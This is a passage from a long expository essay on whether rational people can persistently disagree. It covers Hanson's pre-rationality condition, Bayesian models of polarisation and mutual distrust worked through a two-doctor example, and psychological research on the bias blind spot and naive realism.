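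Cowen and Hanson also estimate how rare the exceptions must be. They call a person meta-rational who seeks the truth, understands the theory of disagreement and has no self-favouring prior. Two meta-rational people who recognised each other would stop having self-favouring disagreements. If N people each have C long conversations with random partners, and a fraction f of them are meta-rational, there should be about f²CN/2 such pairs. With two billion people, 100 conversations each and one meta-rational person in 10,000, the formula gives 1,000 pairs. With the same fraction among two million academics who have 1,000 conversations each, it gives ten. They know of no such pair, apart from cult-like or fan-like relationships, and conclude that hardly anyone is meta-rational.

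This is weak evidence, because nobody has searched for these pairs, and an agreement between two people attracts little attention. The charge of dishonesty is not fully supported either. The judge and the administrator have conflicts of interest, so a critic can object to their conduct without a view about priors. When someone asks John why he thinks so well of himself, he will usually point to evidence, such as a project that went well. Cowen and Hanson attribute this to self-deception, but to show that John is breaking his own standard, they would have to show that his evidence is too weak. They also concede that the charge does not apply to anyone who accepts self-favouring priors and stops criticising others for having them.

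### Where priors come from

That concession leaves open whether self-favouring priors are irrational. Anyone who thinks rational people must have a common prior will call such priors irrational. In support of common priors, Cowen and Hanson point out that people would find it disturbing if the honest opinions of two witnesses or jurors depended on personal characteristics unrelated to what they knew about the crime.

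Their second argument starts from a single person. Most people agree that a person should keep the same prior throughout life, and conditionalisation presupposes this. If the reason is that each earlier self is the immediate cause of the next, then children might have to share their parents' prior for the same reason. Since all humans have a common ancestor, they would all have to have the same prior. Few people go this far, and anyone who doubts that conception is the right kind of cause can reject the step from parents to children.

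Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, considers only what one person can consistently believe about how they came by their own prior, without assuming that people with the same information should agree. If you were convinced that fleas sing, and then learned that your conviction came from an experiment that physically altered people's brains to give them odd beliefs, you would probably think it irrational to keep the belief.

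In a standard model, this kind of reasoning is impossible. Everyone's prior is common knowledge in every state, so nobody can assign a probability to having received a different one. Hanson therefore adds an imaginary earlier stage, at which nobody yet knows who will receive which prior. A person's credences at that stage are their pre-prior, q. He then requires that, for every event E,

q(E | who received which prior) = p(E)

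where p is the prior that the person received. He calls this the pre-rationality condition. A person's prior must equal what they would get by conditionalising their pre-prior on the news of which priors everyone received. This has to hold for every prior that the person might have received, and not only for the actual one. Different people may have different pre-priors.

Suppose someone tossed a fair coin when the two village doctors were born, and the result determined their priors. On heads, the first doctor got a prior of 0.7 for malaria and the second got 0.3. On tails, these were swapped. Both doctors know this and think the coin had nothing to do with which disease would reach the village decades later.

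The condition requires the first doctor's pre-prior to have q(malaria | heads) = 0.7 and q(malaria | tails) = 0.3. But if the coin is unrelated to the disease, these two probabilities must be equal, so the doctor fails the condition. The doctor can meet it while keeping the coin unrelated to the disease only if the two priors are equal, so that the doctors receive the same prior however the coin lands.

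The first doctor can keep both priors by giving up the belief that the coin is unrelated to the disease. The pre-prior would then have to look like this:

| Coin | Malaria | Bird flu |
|---|---|---|
| Heads (first doctor receives 0.7) | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Tails (first doctor receives 0.3) | 0.15 | 0.35 |

On these figures, the coin had a 70% chance of landing heads if malaria was coming and a 30% chance if bird flu was coming. The second doctor, who received a prior of 0.3 if the coin landed heads and 0.7 if it landed tails, would need to believe the reverse, that the coin was more likely to land tails if malaria was coming. Each doctor must believe that the coin tended to give them the more accurate prior. Two such people can have different priors only if they also disagree about where the priors came from, which explains the title of Hanson's paper.

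Each doctor must also believe that, once they conditionalise on their own prior, the other's prior makes no further difference to the probability of any event. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson sums up what each person must believe as "my prior had special origins".

In his own example, two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite or infinite, and they attribute the disagreement to different priors. Under the pre-rationality condition, neither can believe that nature was equally likely to have switched their priors whatever the size of the universe. Each must think that they would have leaned towards a smaller universe only in circumstances where a smaller universe was more likely, and that the other's leaning is correlated with the universe's size only to the extent that it is correlated with their own.

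This is hard to reconcile with what scientists believe about inheritance. If there were a gene for optimism, Mendel's rules would give a brother and sister the same chance of inheriting it, and neither would be more likely to get it in a world where optimism was justified than in one where it wasn't. Hanson sees the same difficulty with culture, since there is little reason to think some children are better than others at copying only the attitudes that track the truth. The condition still allows a prior to depend on attitudes shared by the whole species, but such attitudes can't explain why two humans differ.

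Hanson allows the condition to include background information, in answer to the objection that nobody knew about Mendel's rules at the imaginary stage before they had a prior. If B is what we have since learned about how people come by their priors, the requirement becomes q(E | who received which prior, and B) = p(E | B), and the same conclusions follow.

### Objections to pre-rationality

Morris and Gul, writing before Hanson's paper, did not accept Aumann's argument for common priors. Cowen and Hanson mention one of Morris's reasons, which concerns games with several stable outcomes. For example, drivers can all keep left or all keep right. Two people who knew only that other drivers were rational could reasonably expect different conventions, and so might start from different priors. Cowen and Hanson reply that players have the same prior within each stable outcome. Drivers who already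 share a convention would agree about it, but that does not settle what newcomers should expect before they know the convention.

Hanson's argument is harder for such sceptics to dismiss, because it allows people to start with different pre-priors. They have to reject the pre-rationality condition or believe that their own priors had special origins. Someone who thinks the priors could not have been exchanged can also reject the argument, because it compares what happened with what would have happened if they had been.

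Wei Dai, who wrote two online posts about the paper, rejected the condition. Demski's *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes Wei Dai's example of a robot whose programmer tosses a coin to decide whether the robot will assign a probability of 2/3 or 1/3 to the outcome of later coin tosses. To be pre-rational, the robot would have to think that the programmer's toss was evidence about the later ones, though it plainly was not. The robot can admit this without breaking any law of probability. Wei Dai concluded that pre-rational people must believe that a rational process created them, which is often implausible. Hanson replied that his condition has little to do with whether one's creator was rational, and that the point is to account for information about how one came to be.

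Wei Dai's conclusion looks right as a reading of the mathematics, because the condition covers priors that a person might have received but did not. Suppose that in the experiment on belief in singing fleas, a coin decided whether the experimenters would alter your brain, and they left you alone. The condition still requires your pre-prior to make singing fleas likely given that the coin had landed the other way. You don't believe that fleas' abilities depend on the coin, so you fail the condition too, although nobody has interfered with you. The sensible response is to keep your actual belief and say that the altered one would have been a mistake.

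So the condition can show that a person's beliefs about their own origins do not fit their possible priors, but not which prior is at fault. Each of the village doctors can blame the other by saying that the other's prior is an accident that carries no information, like the belief in singing fleas. To justify this, a doctor needs a reason to think that their own prior isn't the same kind of accident, and in the case of the coin neither has one.

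Wei Dai also complained that Hanson does not explain how someone who fails the condition should change, and Demski agrees. Knowledge about genes is supposed to make people pre-rational, but Hanson does not say what their priors must be like for it to do so. Demski still shares Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with a robot that knows its beliefs came from an irrelevant coin toss and keeps them anyway. Demski imagines that cosmic rays occasionally alter a robot's beliefs. A designer could build the robot to look for signs of such damage and repair its beliefs, which seems like the kind of improvement Hanson has in mind.

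Hanson replied that nobody should expect a complete method for becoming rational, and that theorists can make progress by collecting constraints one at a time. Demski accepted this for a first proposal and compared pre-rationality to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. When John Nash proposed the concept, he did not have to explain how players would reach an equilibrium. But theorists later found that reaching one is often very difficult, and many came to see a less demanding concept as more realistic. Demski thinks it will count against pre-rationality if nobody can explain how a person would become pre-rational.

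Another difficulty is that no actual person has a pre-prior. Demski doubts that a condition on pre-priors can bind people who don't have them, but thinks something in the idea may be worth saving. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, has a more basic objection. According to Demski, Yudkowsky holds that every justification has to stop somewhere, so finding some bias in the process that produced a prior is not enough reason to abandon it.

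A commenter under Demski's post suggested treating the discovery of an optimism gene like the discovery that one's forecasts had been too high. Someone who had never checked their forecasts should lower them, but someone who had checked them and found them accurate would learn nothing from the gene, because they had already corrected for its effects. The commenter saw no reason to think that the species' average opinion would be better than one's own. The suggestion gives the two astronomers little help, because they can't check many forecasts about the size of universes, but it could help the village doctors, who can compare their past diagnoses with what the patients turned out to have.

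Wei Dai thought that if the argument works for probabilities, it should also work for utilities. If two people should move their beliefs closer together because the beliefs differ only by genetic chance, it is not obvious why they shouldn't do the same with their desires. Hanson thinks the argument does not extend to utilities. Demski agrees that averaging values seems less reasonable than averaging beliefs, but finds the distinction somewhat fuzzy. The question does not affect two doctors who already want the same villagers to live.

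## How each side comes to judge the other incompetent

A doctor can decide that a colleague reasons badly without starting from a prior that favours her own reasoning. She only needs to be fairly sure of her diagnosis and slightly unsure of the colleague's competence. When the colleague disagrees, Bayes' rule lowers her credence in both.

### One dissent, two updates

Suppose the first doctor is 95% confident that the disease is malaria and 90% confident that the colleague is reliable, and treats the two questions as unrelated. A reliable doctor names the right disease 90% of the time, and an unreliable one 50% of the time. The colleague then diagnoses bird flu.

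| Possibility | Credence before | Chance that the colleague says bird flu | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria, colleague reliable | 0.855 | 0.1 | 0.0855 | 0.486 |
| Malaria, colleague unreliable | 0.095 | 0.5 | 0.0475 | 0.270 |
| Bird flu, colleague reliable | 0.045 | 0.9 | 0.0405 | 0.230 |
| Bird flu, colleague unreliable | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.014 |

The products add up to 0.176, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The first doctor's credence in malaria falls to 0.76, and their credence that the colleague is reliable falls to 0.72. If the colleague started out 0.95 confident of bird flu, and as confident in the first doctor's reliability as the first doctor was in the colleague's, the same calculation leaves the colleague with a credence of 0.76 in bird flu and 0.72 in the first doctor's reliability. Both doctors now think the other is less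 reliable than they did before, though neither made an arithmetic mistake.

How far each credence falls depends on where the first doctor started.

| Credence in malaria before | Credence in malaria after | Credence that the colleague is reliable (0.90 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.64 |

A doctor with no view about the disease learns nothing about the colleague's reliability from the colleague's opinion, and mostly adopts that opinion. A doctor who starts out 0.999 confident in a diagnosis hardly changes it when the colleague disagrees, and responds almost entirely by lowering their estimate of the colleague's reliability. But a single disagreement can't push that estimate below 0.64, because even reliable doctors are wrong one time in ten.

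More disputes can further lower the first doctor's credence that the colleague is reliable. Suppose the doctors go on to disagree about two unrelated cases, and the first doctor is 0.95 confident each time. That credence falls to 0.41 and then to 0.16. The first doctor's credence in the original diagnosis recovers from 0.76 to 0.84 and then to 0.91, because the dissent that lowered it now seems to have come from someone unreliable.

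All of this depends on how the first doctor rates their own diagnosis. At the start they give it a 95% chance of being right, and would give the colleague's only 86% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5). If they gave their own 86% too, the disagreement would leave the two diagnoses equally likely to be right, but their credence that the colleague is reliable would still fall from 0.90 to 0.79, since two reliable doctors seldom disagree. Philosophers dispute whether a person may use a contested judgment as evidence that whoever contests it is unreliable.

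### Two unlucky doctors

The commenter on *The Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma* used the same kind of calculation to argue that neither village doctor need be irrational. In the commenter's version, both doctors are excellent and have run the same sensible tests, but through extreme bad luck one of them got results that make the wrong disease 99.5% likely. Also by bad luck, each has found evidence that makes it 99.5% likely that the other is horrendously incompetent, although neither is.

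The commenter assumed that an incompetent doctor would reach the colleague's diagnosis 10% of the time, whichever disease the patient had. They assumed a competent doctor would reach it 99% of the time if the patient had bird flu and 0.1% of the time if the patient had malaria.

| Possibility | Credence before | Chance of the colleague's diagnosis | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria, colleague incompetent | 0.990 | 0.1 | 99.5% |
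| Malaria, colleague competent | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.005% |
| Bird flu, colleague incompetent | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Bird flu, colleague competent | 0.000025 | 0.99 | 0.02% |

So each doctor is about 99.5% sure that their own view is right and the other doctor is incompetent.

The calculation starts from a very low opinion of the colleague, so it shows how such an opinion survives a disagreement, not how it arises. But a doctor could also reach a low opinion after starting with a much better one. With the other figures unchanged, a doctor who gave the colleague a 50% chance of being competent would end up 94% sure of "I am right and my colleague is incompetent". One who started 90% sure that the colleague was competent would end up 65% sure of the same thing.

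Another commenter objected that the doctors could end the dispute by sharing all their evidence, including whatever made each think the other incompetent. The first commenter replied that neither Aumann's theorem nor MBlume's story covers that much communication.

Pooling evidence works for doctors who have a common prior and believe each other's reports, and here it would take both to 50%. But if the second doctor says "I tested forty patients and found no parasites", the first learns only that a colleague they consider almost certainly incompetent said so. Sharing evidence therefore works best before distrust sets in.

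### The same evidence, opposite conclusions

In *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), the physicist E. T. Jaynes points out that probability theory does not guarantee that two people who receive the same news will move closer in their views. Stults (2009) reproduces the passage, which is about public controversies, in the blog post *converging and diverging views*. Television viewers learn only that a reporter claimed an event happened. Jaynes argued that if a listener thinks deception more probable than the claim, hearing it will have the opposite effect to the one the speaker intended. Scientists can agree quickly because they rarely suspect each other of deception, whereas people expect it from almost everyone who talks about politics.

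A reader of the blog objected that even a deceitful opponent is slightly more likely to make a claim if it is true, so hearing it should never lower one's credence. This corrects Jaynes's condition, since a claim should lower one's credence only if the speaker would be more likely to make it when it is false, and a low opinion of the speaker does not ensure that. But that can happen, as when a bank's managers announce that the bank is sound mainly when it is in trouble.

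Suppose honest managers would make the announcement 90% of the time if the bank were sound and 10% of the time if it weren't, while dishonest managers would make it 30% of the time if the bank were sound and 70% if it weren't. Two customers both accept these figures. One starts with credence 0.8 that the bank is sound and 0.9 that its managers are honest, and after the announcement both credences rise to about 0.95. The other starts with credences of 0.2 and 0.1, which fall to about 0.12 and 0.04.

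These customers have moved apart on both questions at once. According to *Bayesian Polarization* (2025), Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff proved that Bayesians cannot polarise when their uncertainty concerns a single quantity with finitely many values. Later examples of Bayesian polarisation added a second uncertainty, on which people did not polarise. *Bayesian Polarization* shows that people can polarise on every dimension at once. For the doctors, those dimensions would be the disease and the colleague's competence.

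*Belief polarization is not always irrational*, by Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), shows when the same evidence can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions, even though they agree about how evidence depends on its causes and differ only in their priors about the underlying facts. This can happen only if some fact other than the disputed claim affects the evidence by a route that does not pass through the claim. For example, a high cholesterol reading might suggest one disease in patients with low blood sugar and another in patients with high blood sugar. Two doctors who expect different blood sugar levels could then see the same reading and each become surer of a different diagnosis.

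Jern and colleagues applied this to a 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups became surer of what they already thought. Psychologists have usually treated this as simply irrational. But suppose Alice has credence 0.8 that the death penalty deters crime and 0.8 that most experts think it doesn't, while Bob has credence 0.8 that it doesn't and 0.8 that most experts think it does. Both believe that, because researchers tend to find what they expect, studies usually come out right when most experts are right and are equally likely to come out either way when most experts are wrong.

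Given those assumptions, two contradictory studies raise Alice's credence from 0.8 to 0.88 and lower Bob's from 0.2 to 0.12. The contradiction suggests that the experts are wrong, which Alice and Bob both already expected. Each one's credence in this rises from 0.68 to 0.86, although they disagree about what the experts think.

Jern and colleagues claim only that the results of the 1979 experiment do not rule out that people reasoned like this. To see whether such cases depend on carefully chosen numbers, they simulated pairs of reasoners with random probabilities. In the networks that allow divergence, between 4.8% and 11.7% of the pairs diverged.

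They also tested 417 people on an invented medical problem with four diseases in two classes. Each person saw a chart of how common the diseases were, judged which class the patient's disease belonged to, and then saw two contradictory test results. For some, the chart gave a good reason to dismiss one of the results, so by Bayes' rule they should have become more confident in their first judgement. When the experimenters pointed out that the two tests could not both be accurate, 43% of this group became more confident, against 22% of a control group. Without the reminder, the most common response in this group was to become less confident.

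### When the evidence never runs out

Two doctors who distrust each other's reports could still watch the same tests on the same patient. In the standard model, they would eventually agree, however different their priors, if each test result is informative and they know how informative it is. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) proved in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that a tiny doubt about what the results mean can prevent this agreement.

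In their example, the first doctor starts with credence 1/3 in malaria and is almost certain that the test names the right disease about 80% of the time. The second starts with credence 2/3 and is almost certain that it does so about 75% of the time. Each leaves a tiny probability that the results have nothing to do with the disease, in which case any proportion of positives is as likely as any other. They know each other's priors and watch the same endless series of tests, of which 80% come back positive for malaria.

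The first doctor had predicted 80% positives in malaria and becomes almost certain of that diagnosis. The second had expected 75% in malaria and 25% in bird flu. Because 80% over so many patients fits neither, the second concludes that the test is useless and keeps the probability of malaria at 2/3. If 75% had been positive, the second doctor would have become certain and the first would have stayed at 1/3. Whatever the proportion of positives, their probabilities remain at least 1/3 apart. Before the first test, each doctor is nearly sure that they will learn the truth and the other will not.

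The result here depends on how the doctors react to a surprising proportion. In the standard model, the second doctor would attribute the difference between 75% and 80% to chance, even after a million patients. Acemoglu and colleagues think people would be more likely to question their assumptions. For example, a university president who has heard that a journal publishes only exceptional work will be impressed by a candidate with three papers in it, but will doubt that description of the journal if the candidate has 2,000.

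The result does not hold for every kind of doubt. In one family of cases that Acemoglu and colleagues analyse, lasting disagreement appears if the probability of surprising proportions tapers off slowly, but not if it tapers off as fast as a normal distribution does. They also show that the two people's beliefs can stay close for a long time before separating. The result does not contradict Aumann's theorem, because the doctors start from different priors, but it weakens the hope that enough shared experience will give people a common prior.

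People with a common prior can also end up far apart if they learn things second-hand. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) models news that spreads through a network and may be garbled each time someone passes it on. If everybody knew the rate of garbling and had enough contacts, everybody would learn the truth. If people are slightly unsure of the rate, those near the original sources still learn the truth, but those far away hardly change their minds. A health scientist and an ordinary reader can therefore keep disagreeing about whether avocados are good for you even though neither has reasoned badly.

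*Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) relaxes a different assumption, about the form evidence takes. Alice and Bob give three possibilities the same prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A scientific panel then reports that the true probabilities are either (0.3, 0.375, 0.325) or (0.335, 0.405, 0.26). The report rules out none of the possibilities, so Bayes' rule alone does not determine how to respond. Alice and Bob each adopt whichever set is closer to the prior, but they measure closeness differently. Alice picks the second set and Bob the first, although they would agree after any ordinary evidence, which rules out possibilities.

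### Learning whom to trust

In most of these models, people start with an opinion about how reliable a source is. Economists have also studied how people form such opinions when they cannot check the answers.

Hsiaw and Cheng, in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, attribute many disputes over economics, climate science and medicine to an error they call pre-screening. Someone who pre-screens first uses an expert's statements to judge the expert's credibility, then uses that judgement to decide how much weight the same statements deserve, so the evidence counts twice. If the first doctor did this, the colleague's dissent would lower the doctor's credence that the colleague was reliable from 0.9 to 0.72, as before. The doctor would then discount the dissent as coming from someone with a 0.72 chance of being reliable, and would end up 0.84 sure of malaria instead of 0.76.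 A correct reasoner would reach 0.84 after a second, separate dispute.

Hsiaw and Cheng conclude from this that disputes about experts' credibility produce disputes about substance, that first impressions of an expert have lasting effects, and that too little trust is hard to undo. Two people who make this mistake can disagree even if they have the same prior and information, because they met the experts in a different order. Unlike in the doctors' calculation, the distrust here comes from an actual error.

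In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, by Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), the error is smaller and people process everything else correctly. They follow a long series of topics, such as whether masks work or how much fraud there was in an election. On each topic they form a rough opinion from their own reasoning and experience, then compare it with what their news sources report. They never learn the true answers, so they judge a source by how often it matches their own opinions, which they take to be unbiased. In the long run, their trust in a source settles at

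trust = source's accuracy + (own bias × source's bias) / own accuracy

Accuracy here is correlation with the truth, and bias is correlation with a political position, after removing whatever the position has in common with the truth. Suppose a conservative's reasoning has an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.15. The conservative's trust in a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.8 is 0.8. Their trust in a conservative source with an accuracy of only 0.3 and a bias of 0.7 is 0.3 + (0.15 × 0.7)/0.2 = 0.825, so they trust the less accurate source more. A liberal with the same accuracy and an equal and opposite bias has a trust of −0.225 in the conservative source, and so thinks its reports tend to point away from the truth.

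A small bias matters because people judge a source's accuracy by dividing how closely it matches their own reasoning by their own accuracy. People who know that their own reasoning is weak expect even a perfect source to match it only loosely, so they treat a slightly better match as strong evidence of quality. If they are unsure how good their own reasoning is, they may also come to overrate it, because a biased person can explain a close match with a biased source by supposing that both are accurate. Seeing a wide range of sources may reduce the disagreement, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

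The assumption that one's own reasoning is unbiased is clearly too strong, but Gentzkow and colleagues show that people cannot simply drop it. Someone with no standard they trust could never tell an accurate source from a useless one, or from one that is always wrong. The results still hold if people admit to a small bias. Each village doctor is in a similar position, and can judge the colleague only against their own diagnosis until a patient's outcome shows who was right.

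In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Horner and Onuchic (2026) consider judges who must use competing sources to work out both who the real expert is and what is true. Judges with more precise private information are more likely to get both right. Exposure to sources of uncertain reliability may therefore widen the gap between well-informed and badly informed audiences.

*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a society of simulated agents who revise their opinions and their distrust of each other at the same time. Each agent has opinions on a list of issues and a separate level of distrust towards every other agent. It treats what another agent says as a noisy report of the truth, and its distrust of the speaker determines how much noise it expects. An agent can distrust another so much that, instead of ignoring the other's statements, it expects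 them to mislead, as the second bank customer did.

### Expecting one's own opinions to shift

Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, thinks most rational models of polarisation leave out the important fact that people can often predict which way their own opinions will move. *Rational Polarization* gives the example of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between graduate study at Harvard and Oxford. Most Oxford students accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, and most Harvard students rejected it. Cohen had no view, but could predict that if he chose Oxford he would come to accept the distinction, even though his choice was no evidence for it.

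Standard Bayesians can't have such expectations, because their current credence must equal the average of the credences they might come to hold, weighted by probability. In the first example of the two doctors, the colleague had a 0.176 chance of disagreeing, which would lower the first doctor's credence in the colleague's reliability to 0.72, and a 0.824 chance of agreeing, which would raise it to 0.94. The weighted average is 0.9, where the doctor began. The doctors and spectators in the models of Jern and colleagues obey the same rule. They can't predict that they will move apart, though an observer who has seen the evidence can.

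Dorst proposes that predictable drift can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a rational person can be unsure how to respond to it. Suppose you see a few letters with gaps between them and must say whether some word completes the pattern. If you find a word, you should be certain that one exists. If you don't, there may be no such word or you may have missed it, so your credence that one exists should stay near 50%. If you find a word 30% of the time and otherwise fall only to 45%, your credence after the search will average about 61%. You can therefore start out thinking that about half of a long series of such puzzles have a solution, and expect to end up confident that more than half do.

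A standard Bayesian will object that your credence should fall further. If half the puzzles have solutions and you find a word in 30% of all puzzles, you miss a solution in 20%. A failed search should therefore lower your credence to about 29%, which brings the average back to exactly 50%. Dorst rejects the assumption behind this objection, that a rational person is always sure whether they have responded rationally. Updates such as the one in the puzzle are still expected to make you more accurate. The dispute is about how well people can know what to infer from their own failure to find something. The objection is convincing for someone with a record of thousands of puzzles, but less so for someone searching a single argument for flaws.

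Dorst uses this search for flaws to connect the puzzle with politics. People's existing beliefs make it easier for them to recognise flaws in arguments against their side than in arguments for it. Each search can be a sensible way to find the truth, but a long series of them can still carry two friends to opposite extremes.

Dorst and some old friends ended up with opposite political opinions, and anyone could have predicted both outcomes from where they went to live. If predictable opinions are irrational, Dorst's are too, and Dorst cannot consistently hold an opinion while calling it irrational. Dorst could say that only the friends reasoned badly, but calls that desperate. Dorst therefore wants a rational explanation of the disagreement. If both sides may have reasoned well from ambiguous evidence, each can keep its opinion without having to think the other incompetent.

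## How people explain each other's dissent

Dorst tries to explain political disagreement without calling either side irrational. But when psychologists ask people why somebody disagrees with them, the usual answer is that the other person is biased. The same people find little sign of bias in themselves.

The social psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward traced the way people explain each other's dissent to what they called naive realism, the conviction that one sees things as they are. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe how it leads to accusations. People who are sure that their opinion reflects the facts expect any reasonable person with the same information to share it. When someone doesn't, they look for the reason in that person, perhaps a trait such as selfishness or a bias that distorts what the person sees. This does little harm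 in a disagreement about the thermostat, but in politics opponents can accuse each other of many biases, including self-interest, peer pressure and the influence of the media.

### The bias blind spot

People think they are less biased than others even when nobody has disagreed with them. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) named this tendency in *The Bias Blind Spot*. They asked 24 Stanford students how strongly they and the average American showed eight biases, such as taking credit for success but blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. When another 30 students compared themselves with their classmates, the gap was smaller (5.05 against 5.85) and statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. In a third survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport also rated themselves less biased than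 the other travellers.

People did not claim to be better in every way. The second group of students rated themselves slightly more prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take, although this difference could have been due to chance. For the airport survey, six psychology students sorted 16 biases by how aware people are of committing them. Travellers claimed an advantage of about half a point on the biases that people seldom notice in themselves, and almost none on the rest. But people tend to be more ashamed of the biases they don't notice, and when Pronin and colleagues sorted the biases by shamefulness instead, the contrast was slightly larger. It is therefore unclear whether travellers claimed an advantage because they failed to notice their biases or because they wanted to look good.

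Telling people about a bias did not make most of them admit to it. Pronin and colleagues had 91 Stanford students compare themselves with their peers on six traits, and 79 rated themselves above average overall. The students then read that 70 to 80% of people rate themselves this way. Only 24% of the 79 conceded that they would score lower on objective measures than they had rated themselves, while 63% said that their ratings were accurate and 13% that they had been too modest. If about half of the 91 were really above average, at least 33 of the 79 were wrong.

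In a review, Pronin (2006) called the tendency to see others as more biased than oneself "broad and pervasive", and later work with larger samples supports this. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, built a scale on which people rate how prone they and the average American are to 14 biases, from 1 to 7. A person's score is the average difference between the two ratings. Among 661 American online workers, the mean score was 1.48. About 85% rated themselves less biased than the average American, by a difference that was at least marginally significant, and only one person rated themselves significantly more biased. When 83 people from an earlier sample retook the test after eight days, their two scores had a correlation of 0.80.

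People with high blind-spot scores do not seem to be less biased than others, though they think they are. In one group of 100, the score was unrelated to performance on decision-making tests. In another group of 101, people with higher scores did slightly worse on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Scopelliti and colleagues also gave some of 297 people a short lesson on the habit of explaining behaviour by personality when the situation explains it better. The lesson reduced this error in most people, but had no significant effect on those with scores above 2.55.

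These samples are limited because Stanford students and online workers may really be less biased than the average American in some respects. That difference cannot explain the gap between students and their own classmates, but that gap was smaller and was measured in 30 people.

### Judging oneself from the inside

Pronin, Gilovich and Ross attribute the blind spot partly to the different evidence people use to judge themselves and others. To check whether they are biased, people search their own thoughts. Most biases work outside awareness, so they usually find nothing even when they are biased. The village doctor who has misread the tests feels the same as one who has read them correctly. People can't search anyone else's thoughts, so they judge others by their conclusions and by general ideas about how people behave. If a conclusion suits someone's interests or earlier opinions, they assume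 those produced it.

To test this, they asked Harvard students to rate either themselves or the average Harvard student for bias, and then say how they had reached the rating. Students who rated themselves reported relying more on looking inside their own heads than on theories of human behaviour, while those who rated the average student reported the reverse. In both groups, the more people relied on looking inside the head, the less bias they saw.

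This might only mean that people use the best information they have. In a follow-up, students said that they should assess themselves by consulting their own thoughts, but that the average Harvard student would assess themselves better by consulting theories of human behaviour. The average student can see their own thoughts just as well, so this difference does not come from a lack of access.

Joyce Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross found that showing a bias can make people more confident that they don't have it. One group of participants rated themselves on several traits, while another only considered how they would do so. Those who had rated themselves were less willing to admit that they had flattered themselves, even when they had.

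Asking people how they judged themselves is an odd way to test the claim that people don't know how they form judgements. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross say that people can report what they were thinking, but not the processes that produced their conclusions. This distinction justifies the method only if people consciously choose between looking inward and consulting a theory.

The wording of the questions may also create some of the gap. In the first Stanford survey, each description began "Psychologists have claimed that people" behave a certain way. Respondents who believed this would rate the average American high but could still rely on their own experience when rating themselves. Pronin and colleagues noticed the problem and changed the phrase to "some people" in the later surveys. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) compared explanations based on how people interpret the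 questions with the introspection account and with the possibility that people who claim to be less biased really are. The blind spot appeared again, and the explanation based on interpretation had the most support. The tendency to give these answers is well established, but its cause is still uncertain.

### From disagreement to blame

Pronin and colleagues also studied pairs of people who disagreed. Twenty pairs of students took what they thought was a test of social intelligence. The experimenter told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had scored in the 80th percentile, and told the other that they had scored in the 30th. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test more valid than the other did. The students then read about the tendency to prefer tests on which one does well, and rated how much their own score had influenced their opinion of the test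 and how much their partner's score had influenced their partner's opinion. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.30 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves.

Almost all of this difference came from the students with high scores, who gave their partners 5.00 and themselves 3.67. Students with low scores gave their partners 3.60 and themselves 3.40. But the low scorers' opinions of the test were further from the middle of the scale, so the high scorers may have been right that their partners' scores had influenced them more. No student rated someone who had reached the same opinion, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference was due to disagreement.

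In a survey about American policy in Afghanistan after the attacks of September 11, 2001, participants chose one of five positions, ranging from all-out war on terrorism to diplomacy alone. Some then rated how much good reasons, such as knowledge of the region, and biases, such as wishful thinking, had shaped their own view. Others rated people who shared their view. Both groups gave similar answers, crediting the view mostly to good reasons. They saw more bias behind the position they found next most acceptable, and much more behind the one they liked least.

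Introspection alone doesn't explain this well. People can't see into the minds of those who agree with them either, yet they judged those people as kindly as themselves. Naive realism fits better, because people see no reason to look for bias in someone they think reached the right answer.

In another study, Ross, McGuire and Minson had Stanford students read an anonymous student's opinions on ten issues, including abortion and the death penalty. The more these opinions differed from their own, the less the students thought good reasons outweighed bias in the other student's views (a correlation of −0.47). This was mostly because they saw fewer good reasons (−0.58), and only slightly because they saw more bias (0.18).

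People also judge the influence of background differently depending on whose it is. Ehrlinger and colleagues asked Arab and Jewish students about the Middle East, white and minority students about affirmative action, and varsity and other athletes about who should use a weight room. Members of each group thought their own background did more to clarify their view of the question, and less to distort it, than the other group's background did for its members.

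Kennedy and Pronin (2008), in *When disagreement gets ugly*, argue that people who disagree see each other as biased, so they act in ways that escalate the conflict, which makes each look more biased to the other. In the first experiment, as described in Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases*, participants read a university president's explanation of her position on affirmative action. The more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was, and it made no significant difference whether her position was moderate or extreme.

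Next, participants said how they would deal with a senator who opposed them on an issue they cared about. If a psychological profile described the senator as prone to bias, participants were more inclined to attack the senator's credibility and less inclined to listen, although nearly everyone still preferred cooperation overall. Finally, participants judged an opponent who used aggressive tactics to be more biased than a cooperative one, and were more inclined to respond aggressively to that opponent.

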